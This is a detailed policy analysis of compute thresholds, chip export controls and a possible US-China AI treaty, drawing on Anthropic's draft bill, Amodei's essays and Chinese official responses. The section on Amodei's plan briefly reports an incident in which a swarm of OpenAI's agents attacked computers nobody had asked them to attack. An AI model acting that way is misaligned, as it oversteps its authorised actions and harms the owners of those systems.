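In an October 17 post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. Sacks said leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He added that a startup fine-tuning an open-weight model of 10^25 FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", in a statement quoted in English in OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*. He accused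 Anthropic of regulatory capture, in this case using the law to burden its competitors.

Amodei had answered that charge in August, before the draft became public. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft against four criticisms, none of which was about the compute threshold. They concerned state laws, the government's power to block a model, how much threatened harm triggers that power, and whether the text took account of the summer's AI incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic did promise to revise the bill, but in response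 to safety advocates who thought it too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The revenue and spending limits weaken Sacks's example a good deal. Under the June framework, a startup that stayed below both limits could fine-tune any open-weight model without taking on the duties. It is unclear whether the bill keeps these limits, since Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions them only as part of the framework. If the bill drops them, Sacks's reading still depends on whether the bill treats the fine-tuner as a developer. He is also a committed opponent of this kind of regulation, so his "presumably" deserves some caution.

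Small companies would be harder to exempt in an international agreement. A company with hardly any revenue could still train a dangerous model, and a government could place a large training run in such a company. A $500 million revenue limit might also exempt Chinese developers that give their models away while still applying to their American competitors, so China would have a reason to ask for the exemption and the United States would have a reason to refuse it. Without an exemption, a trigger at 10^25 FLOP would apply to every Chinese company that trained above it, and perhaps to everyone who built on the results.

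China would also care about who can change the threshold. Anthropic's framework has a government agency review its criteria at least once a year, and it warns that dangerous models may need less training compute over time. An international body with the same power could lower a threshold that had exempted Chinese companies when China joined.

### Room to catch up

The argument for a high ceiling depends on growth in training compute. If China's largest training run uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that figure triples each year, it will pass 8 × 10^26 in three years. A ceiling at 3 × 10^25 would not constrain Chinese companies at first, but by then it would limit them to a twenty-seventh of the compute they could otherwise use in a single run.

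American runs would grow too. In the table's scenario, the largest run in each country triples every year until it reaches a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The last column shows what China would lose if the ceiling were 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead.

| Years after signing | Largest Chinese run (FLOP) | Largest US run (FLOP) | US lead (orders of magnitude) | China's loss under the lower ceiling (orders of magnitude) |
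|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 0 | 1.5 |

The lower ceiling would end the American lead in training compute on the day of signing. Under the higher one, the lead would take more than three years to disappear, but China would then match the United States at 33 times the compute. The choice depends heavily on what Chinese leaders think could happen in those three years. If they fear that an American company will use its lead to set off an intelligence explosion, waiting is very dangerous and they should want the low ceiling. If they expect AI to matter mainly as an ordinary industrial technology, they can tolerate being behind for a while, and the larger models are worth more to them.

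Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy that fits the second attitude. In this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it accepts models that are a year or two behind and tries to win by deploying them faster in factories, robots and weapons. The essay argues that a government that really believed in superintelligence would not be so relaxed about the gap. But this description of the strategy relies mostly on private conversations, so it is evidence of what some Western observers believe about Beijing and only indirectly of what Beijing believes.

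The ceiling China needs also depends on how long the agreement lasts. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. At threefold annual growth, China's largest run would reach about 7 × 10^27 FLOP after five years, seven times the highest ceiling in any published proposal. Even that ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, would start to hold China back early in the fourth year. A short agreement would limit the harm to China, because China would know when it could renegotiate or leave.

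States could also let the ceiling rise over time. If it started at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and tripled each year, China would have parity and room to grow, provided its chip supply kept up. But Finke has in mind raising the ceiling when safety conditions are met, such as preparedness for rogue AI and for catastrophic misuse. That might happen long before or long after China has the chips to use a higher ceiling.

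Finke expects states to want a way out of an agreement, because their views on the risks and benefits of AI may change faster than their views in other areas of policy. States insist on this less when they fear the technology enough, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspections. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. If Chinese leaders are as relaxed about AI as Astral Codex Ten suggests, they would care more about keeping their freedom of action, through either easy withdrawal or a threshold too high to constrain them.

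Japan outgrew its limit under the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. Any member could end the treaty after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. A training ceiling would set the same number for everyone, but a rising power that had signed a low one could still come to resent it, much as Japan did.

### Permission without chips

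The main objection is that permission to train at 10^27 FLOP is of little use to a state that can't get the chips. Suppose the chip controls kept China's largest run at 3 × 10^25 FLOP while the largest American run kept tripling each year. The United States would reach the ceiling within eight months, and its lead would have grown from 17-fold to 33-fold. A high ceiling without relief from the chip controls would then mostly benefit the United States, which could go on training much as before, while China took on treaty obligations in exchange for permission it couldn't use.

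The threefold growth in the table may well be too generous to China for this reason. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing capacity as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Americans who want stricter rules on training also may not want to offer chips in return. According to thezvi, Amodei backs three bills meant to restrain China in his November essay, at least two of which concern chips.

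China might still find ways to use the room under a high threshold, such as pooling chips that its companies now use separately. A company with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but ten such companies working together would need less than ten months. They would have to give up most of their other work during the run, and chips in different cities exchange data too slowly to match a single large cluster. The government would also have to decide whose model to train. It could probably do all this for a single run it considered vital.

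Domestic chips could also help, even if they are worse than Nvidia's. With chips half as fast as an H100, a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 160,000 chips instead of 80,000. That is expensive, but it doesn't depend on American permission. Renting chips abroad mostly does, since the rule of November 2026, so relying on rented chips to use a high threshold is close to relying on relief from the export controls.

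The objection doesn't apply to the exemption from licensing, which benefits China more when chips are scarce. If the trigger were 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese company that could never train above 3 × 10^25 FLOP would never need a licence, while its American competitors would have to keep applying for them. Tight chip controls make a high licensing trigger more useful to China and a high ceiling less useful. Loosening the controls would do the opposite, because Chinese developers would reach the trigger sooner and would have the chips to train between it and the ceiling.

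## The case that China would reject any threshold while the controls stand

A third view is that China would sign no limit on training as long as the United States withholds advanced chips, whereas the cases for a low ceiling and for a high threshold both assume that it would sign something. People who hold this view regard a compute limit proposed by the United States, which already restricts China's access to chips, as containment presented as safety. Containment was the American policy of hemming in the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Chinese officials now use the word for US technology policy. Much of the evidence comes from Beijing's reaction in September 2026 to an American plan for slowing AI down. Chinese officials did not mention training thresholds in those statements, so it is an inference that China would reject one.

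### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

The plan came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the development of more capable models. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He thought slowing down could give researchers another year or two to work on keeping AI systems under control, without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

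Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missiles.

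In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). If China led in AI, he wrote, Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

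Amodei sees the slowdown and the controls as linked. According to OhmyNews, he argues that the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would get ahead. If American developers were seven months ahead, they could spend up to seven months on safety work without losing first place. Tighter controls that stretched the lead to a year would give them five more. This looks different from Beijing, because the controls would gain that extra time by delaying Chinese developers.

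The US government had not adopted the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a slower pace, but OhmyNews reported that they did not endorse the measures against China. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with China, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes him to be rejecting an American pause that China doesn't join, and complains that he never says whether he would want one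 that included everybody. Amodei's essay also supports three bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access, a restriction he had called for in September.

### The replies from Beijing

Only two of the four Chinese statements that news reports often group as the answer to Amodei are clearly replies to him. The Commerce Ministry made its statement on September 9, three days before his essay came out. It was responding to three US security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Stan presents the ministry's words as a reply to the essay, which looks like a mistake because they match the September 9 statement.

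The most direct official complaint about computing power is still the commerce ministry's response to a US cybersecurity advisory that accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, published in full by Xinhua as *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). The ministry called the accusation further proof that Washington pursues technological hegemony and a "compute monopoly" (算力垄断) to suppress competition. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies. But it also said that the two presidents had already agreed to government talks on AI, and that China was willing to hold constructive discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. It did not ask for the chip controls to change before those discussions.

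On September 13, the magazine *China Cyberspace* published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. He listed six risks from AI, and the fourth is an official version of the containment argument. In the long extracts reproduced in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), he says that certain countries use their advantages in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back. He says they blacklist companies, control technology and monopolise standards in the name of national security, and so keep other countries from importing advanced equipment. The extracts do not mention Amodei, and Chen had probably finished the article before Amodei's essay appeared. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) reports that he also called for more research on China's own computing chips and for deeper international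 cooperation.

The Foreign Ministry answered a question about Amodei on September 14. According to Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI concerns the welfare of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. He did not mention chips or a slower pace. Legal Daily says the question was about American claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States, so he may have been objecting more to warnings about China than to warnings about AI. OhmyNews reports that the ministry added the next day that no single country or company could find an effective solution and that the problem needed genuine multilateralism.

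State media went much further. An editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from AI governance. According to Laurie Chen, the editorial also warned that leaving China out would raise the "risks of loss of control", which seems at odds with the newspaper's view that the risks are only a pretext. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Two days after Guo spoke, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

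An editorial in the *Global Times* does not commit the government to anything, but its central charge has official precedents. In May 2025, after Washington had warned companies against using Huawei's chips, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China" (Bishop, 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*). In the same week, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the American measures a blockade and bullying.

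### How a lag could become a treaty obligation

The complaints about containment support a refusal of thresholds only with some further steps:

1. The chip controls keep China behind the United States in computing power.
2. A threshold would turn that lag from an effect of American policy into an obligation that China had accepted.
3. A state that expects to catch up should not accept such an obligation.

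Chinese executives say the controls hold their companies back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It also quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. American supporters of the controls say that holding China back is the purpose. Anthropic wrote in a paper on what AI competition could look like in 2028 that the main task now is "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to examine closely a safety plan from the same company.

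Whether a threshold would lock in China's lag depends on what else is in the treaty. A ceiling at China's own level would let it match the US in the size of training runs, as the worked example showed. But it would also rule out the one very large run that China could still do under the chip controls if it were willing to wait. And if the treaty limited only training runs, the US would keep its advantage in running experiments and serving users.

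A cap on chip production, which two of the published drafts contain, would come much closer to making China's lag permanent. If one state had ten times as many chips as the other on the day of signing, and factories then stopped adding to the stock, the ratio could change only through trade. The treaty would preserve the American advantage if it lacked the Scher draft's presumption of approval for chip sales between members, or if Washington found reasons to refuse the sales anyway.

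The case also rests on the claim that China will not accept a subordinate position. China's Commerce Ministry made equality its condition for talks, and a treaty can treat two states equally on paper while one of them goes on restricting the other's imports. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that an obvious question from Beijing's side is what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI through the hardware it needs. Training thresholds rest on the same idea, so Chinese officials could easily see them as an extension of the controls.

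China's record on nuclear test bans suggests that it refuses limits while it is behind and considers them once it has what it needs. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year, and in 1996, after 45 tests, it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1963 treaty would have made it much harder for China to develop a bomb, whereas a compute ceiling at the size of China's largest training run would allow everything its companies do today.

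China also has a practical reason to refuse a treaty while the controls stand. Under the Scher draft, it would have to declare all but its smallest clusters. Some of the chips in China were smuggled in, so an honest declaration would help US investigators trace the sellers. Chinese companies might also break Chinese law by cooperating. In its 2025 statement on Huawei's chips, the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped implement the American measures could violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A treaty could forbid using inspection records to enforce export controls, but Beijing would have to trust Washington to comply.

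### Independent inspectors and Party leadership

Even if the Chinese government wanted a threshold, it would have trouble accepting independent enforcement. The Scher draft depends on foreign inspectors and whistleblowers, and Amodei's plan depends on outside evaluators inside each company. All of them must be able to report a violation even if the people responsible for it object. In China, the Communist Party leads the government, the courts and the regulators, and the Party's overall leadership is the first remedy Chen Yixin lists for the risks of AI.

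If a Chinese regulator discovered that a military laboratory had trained a model above the compute threshold, reporting it abroad would mean exposing a project that the regulator's own superiors may have approved. If the regulator stayed silent, US officials could not tell whether it was hiding a violation or had found none. A domestic regulator would therefore do little to reassure the United States, however competent its staff.

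Foreign inspectors would solve this problem, but an engineer who told them about an undeclared training run could be charged with spying. Chen Yixin's ministry enforces the counter-espionage law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data that bear on national security. Chen also warns of foreign spies who use AI to collect state data and commercial secrets. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads Chen's article as a message to Chinese companies and foreign competitors that Beijing will never trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026) relays Gao's comments from the *New York Times*. His reading fits poorly with the call for international cooperation in Chen's article.

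These obstacles make a treaty harder without ruling it out. China has admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Inspectors of a compute treaty could do part of their work by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without reading any company's data. Party control can also help with compliance, because the leadership can order every developer in the country to follow a treaty once it has decided to join. An American president, by contrast, would need two thirds of the Senate to ratify one. The institutional argument is strongest against low thresholds, which would require inspecting many more buildings. If fear of foreign inspectors is the main obstacle, lifting the chip controls would not remove it.

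### The cost of refusing

Refusing a threshold leaves the leader free to scale, and this hurts the state with fewer chips most. Astral Codex Ten puts total American computing power at about ten times China's, with the advantage growing. How much China loses by waiting depends on how fast each side's training runs grow. Without an agreement,

lead after *t* years = lead today × (US growth ÷ Chinese growth)^*t*

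where growth is the factor by which the largest run increases each year. In the worked example the lead today is about 17-fold. If the largest American run tripled every year and the largest Chinese run quadrupled, China would draw level in nearly ten years. If the American run quadrupled and the Chinese one tripled, the lead would be about 30-fold after two years.

The argument for refusal therefore works only if the controls hold China back for now but don't stop it from catching up later. Wang Qi expected the gap to widen in the short term, and Chen Yixin wants China to develop its own chips. A government that expects the controls to hurt for some years and then matter less could reasonably wait. But it would risk something decisive happening in the meantime, which a government that shared Amodei's fear of self-improving AI would find very hard to accept.

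China would lose less by waiting if American companies slowed down anyway. Amodei's first two steps don't require China's agreement, so China could benefit from the slowdown without accepting any limits itself. He proposes using the chip controls to stop China from taking advantage of it. That may protect the American lead, but it does little to persuade China to stop. An article in The New Indian Express applies the game by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay and points out that a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, "not when its chip supply falls". According to the article, Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. Statements like Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" also make agreement harder, because in the game a bigger prize for the winner leaves fewer situations in which both sides would rather pause.

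### Rejecting one plan or every threshold

Beijing's hostility to Amodei's plan is only weak evidence that it would reject a training threshold. The plan centres on the pace of AI self-improvement, and Amodei concedes that limits on the inputs to AI development may be "gameable". China might object separately to the plan's tighter chip controls, the role it gives American companies in writing the rules, its explicit aim of keeping China behind, and its language that treats China as a danger. Falcucci argues in a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that the language alone makes it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate. A compute treaty that the two governments drafted together could avoid most of these objections and still leave the chip controls in place.

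OhmyNews concludes that China objects to an American company writing the speed limit, not to the limit itself. That is a commentator's reading, but it fits the Foreign Ministry's call for multilateralism better than a blanket refusal does. Chinese officials were also willing to talk despite the controls. While the *Global Times* was attacking Amodei, the two governments were planning to discuss the safety of frontier AI that same month, according to Laurie Chen's sources. This shows only that the controls do not rule out every form of cooperation, since talks commit China to much less than accepting inspectors and a ceiling would.

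A settled refusal is hard to tell from a bargaining position. A government that would never accept a threshold while the controls stand has reason to say beforehand that the controls make agreement impossible, but so does a government that would accept one in return for chips.

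## Lifting the controls as the price of agreement

On a fourth view, Beijing's complaints about the chip controls are a bargaining position, and the controls make a deal easier because they give Washington something to offer. China would accept a limit on training, and the United States would sell it chips again. Western researchers have drafted versions of this exchange in some detail, but the public record contains no offer of it by a Chinese or American official. Chinese officials have asked for relief from the controls many times since 2022, but almost always as a trade issue.

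### What China has asked for

Beijing treated the October 2022 controls as a direct attack on China's rise and began calling for their removal in talks with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that President Xi Jinping regularly raised the controls with President Biden.

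The same article contains the only known case in which Chinese officials tied relief from the controls to AI safety. The two governments held talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, and former Biden administration officials have said that the Chinese side made unwinding the controls a condition for progress. This account is second-hand and comes from the American side, and it is unclear what "progress" meant. A limit on training compute would have been very ambitious for a first meeting, so the Chinese officials may have had something much smaller in mind.

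China has had more success in trade talks. In April 2025 the US banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with the controls, and in July it allowed them again. It also lifted restrictions on chip-design software. Wu, in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, points out that Beijing had just signalled goodwill on exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and electronics) and had approved an acquisition by Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software. Wu therefore sees the relief as part of an exchange of concessions. American officials described the relief as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology.

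At a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi and President Trump agreed on a truce. China would not restrict rare earth exports as long as the US neither raised tariffs to prohibitive levels nor expanded an export control list aimed at Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. The truce left existing controls in place. The US kept its promise for a time, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its Entity List of restricted firms, as a Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026) noted.

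When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, chips hardly came up. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken all export controls "that are national security issues" off the table. China's Foreign Ministry announced eight results from the summit without mentioning export controls or making its usual complaint about American technology restrictions. Greer, who had attended the AI safety talks in New York a few days earlier, said nobody raised the controls there either. The Korea Times quotes two explanations. Chan thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks both governments avoid the subject because any visible concession would be unpopular at home.

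The quiet ended after less than two months, when the US restricted remote access to chips on November 16, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry accused the US of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

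*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 was friendly but left the dispute unchanged. Beijing then held back from retaliating. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the US decided what it wanted, and that "we do have many options". Both ministries had complained that the new rule broke an understanding between the presidents, which The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* takes to mean the trade truce. So China's stated grievance was about a trade bargain, even though the US had tightened the controls just as the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety.

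### Drafts that exchange chips for limits

The most developed proposal for such an exchange is the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield modelled it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to states that haven't been found to comply with international safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state outside the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state could buy the chips and build up a large stock of them while it complied, would lose access if it stopped, and could regain access by complying again.

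Belfield would build up the system in four steps:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry hardware that can confirm their location, limit how they connect to other chips, or require several parties to approve their use.
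4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that don't take part in the agency.

The agency's safeguards would build on domestic rules for large training runs, which start by requiring developers to notify the government and might eventually require its approval. Belfield notes that 10^26 FLOP had become a common threshold for such rules, and that governments intended to raise it over time. If the agency adopted that threshold, China would get chips in return for accepting a high licensing threshold, which would restrict it much less than a ceiling.

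Belfield argues that this would be less hostile to China than the present controls, because it offers a way out of them. But he also thinks the agency would more likely start without China, partly because of American fears of espionage and partly because China objects to the chip controls. China would then remain subject to the controls because it hadn't joined, even though the controls were part of the reason it stayed out. To break that circle, somebody would have to offer China membership and chips together.

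The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues ties access to chips to membership. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members deny such chips to everyone else. Scher and colleagues describe the right to keep using chips under supervision as a positive incentive to join. Because the draft includes a presumption of approval for sales between members, China would get most of the relief it could want on chips as soon as it joined, without a separate bargain.

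The article on research, however, restricts topics that include advances in making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to monitor. The United States and its allies already have the best designs and factories, so a freeze would deprive them of future progress, but it could stop China from ever catching up. The wording leaves unclear whether a Chinese factory that learns to do what a Taiwanese one did years ago has made an "advancement". If it has, China would gain the right to buy foreign chips but lose much of its chance to replace them with its own.

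### Leverage and trust

Supporters of the controls often argue that without them China would have no reason to accept a pause. A government agrees to stop racing when it expects to lose, and the controls make a Chinese loss more likely. If the United States first equalised access to chips, China would be in a good position to race and could refuse the pause. In arms control, states give up weapons as part of a treaty rather than before the talks begin. Supporters also argue that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, so lifting them early would give away the advantage without winning back trust.

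The reasoning about timing seems right, but it assumes that somebody is offering the trade. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed controls to obtain a mutual pause, so Chinese officials have no such demand to meet. Greer's remark in September adds to the problem, because a control that Washington will not negotiate over can't serve as a bargaining counter, however much it hurts. The US has not been consistent about this, though. It relaxed the H20 ban during trade talks, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often makes technology threats before meeting Chinese leaders.

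Opponents add that the United States has many other ways to pressure China, but the two countries have very little trust in each other. A treaty needs both pressure and trust, so a policy that adds pressure and reduces trust may make a deal less likely. They also dispute that it is too late to repair the damage. Never imposing the controls would have been best for trust, but lifting them would still be better than keeping them. Relations have recovered from worse, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s and the US granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000.

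China would have to believe that relief, once granted, would last. The H20 ban lasted only three months, and the two rule changes of 2026 went in opposite directions, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably discount any promise that rests on an administrative rule. Relief written into a ratified treaty would be worth more to China, but it would be much harder to get through the Senate.

### Chips that can't be recalled

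The US has a similar problem, because chips sent to China would stay there, while China could break a promise about how to use them at any time. A training run on 100,000 H200s at the usual 40% utilization would pass a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about nine days and one of 10^26 in about a month. The US could cancel the next shipment, but that wouldn't stop the run.

One answer is to deliver the chips in stages, so that China always has something to lose. Suppose the US promises *n* equal shipments. Each is worth *v* to China if it keeps to the ceiling, and an extra *b* if it breaks the ceiling and uses the chips for a forbidden run. After *k* shipments, China gains *b* × *k* by breaking the ceiling and loses the shipments still to come. It has reason to keep its promise as long as

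*b* × *k* ≤ *v* × (*n* − *k*)

In the table there are ten shipments, *v* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Shipments received | Gain from breaking the ceiling | Value of shipments still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0 |

From the seventh shipment on, China does better by cheating. Smaller shipments would not fix this, because at some point most of the chips have arrived and the rest are no longer worth waiting for.

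An open-ended supply of chips would give China a lasting reason to keep its promise. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. If one shipment arrives each year and stays useful for four, China never holds more than four useful shipments, and its gain from cheating never exceeds the value of two. It would lose that much within two years if the supply were cut off. A Chinese government that cared about its chip supply beyond the next two years would therefore keep its promise. The exchange works better as a lasting right to buy chips than as a one-off reward for signing.

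This solution depends on China continuing to need foreign chips. As Chinese chips improve, future shipments become worth less to Beijing, which can also use its own chips for a forbidden training run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, according to most assessments, China was years if not decades away from having its own chip supply chain. How long the US could enforce a ceiling by threatening to stop sales depends on whether that is still true.

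The second option is to deliver chips and watch how China uses them. Scher and colleagues mention a fairly simple physical limit, which is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so these chips could serve users but would be of little use for a large training run. The kind of hardware Belfield describes could go further and require both governments to approve certain uses. Current technology probably has security holes that would let an owner get around remote monitoring, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site until it improves. Inspectors make secret cheating difficult, but they can't prevent China from sending them home and rewiring the chips, after which the US would have perhaps a few weeks to respond. Chinese officials may also see a chip that Washington helps to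 control as a security risk.

Renting chips avoids the problem of recall, because they stay in a data centre outside China and the owner can cut off a customer's access. The US could grant this form of relief without new legislation by approving licences under the November rule. If the owner stopped a suspicious run on 100,000 rented chips after two days, the run would have used only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But the customer can copy the weights of a finished model to China and keep them after the access ends.

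The United States could cut off access to rented chips, which makes renting safe for it but a weak incentive for China. The November rule's 90-day grace period would give a company very little time to move its training elsewhere. If China accepted a ceiling in return for rented chips, it could lose the chips within months and still face pressure to honour the ceiling. It also couldn't undo other concessions, such as disclosing where its data centres are and the time its companies had spent below the limit. Renting might work as a first stage, followed by monitored sales if both sides kept their word.

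Under any of these arrangements, relief would also raise the ceiling that China prefers, as the low-ceiling example showed. Chinese negotiators who expected large deliveries would ask for a higher ceiling from the start, or for one that rises as the chips arrive. American critics would probably object that the United States was conceding both the chips and a higher ceiling. But a verified ceiling would make selling chips to China safer for the United States than it is today. If the ceiling stayed at the size of China's largest current training run, China could use the extra chips to run experiments and serve customers, but not to train a larger model.

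### Whether Beijing still wants the chips

The history of the H200 casts some doubt on the exchange's assumption that China wants to buy US chips. Trump approved the chip for sale to China in late 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the approval into its rules. In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that no Chinese company had bought any. He said the Chinese government was trying to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". The Korea Times reports that Trump and Nvidia pressed Beijing to let the chips in, and that Beijing resisted before allowing a small number of companies to buy limited quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of the year.

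*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter that argues the controls have backfired, reports that Chinese customs officers received instructions in January to block the chips. It also reports that Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Jordamøn thinks American policy had taught Chinese planners that access "could be revoked, restored, and revoked again". These details come from a single partisan source, but the main point is consistent with Lutnick's testimony.

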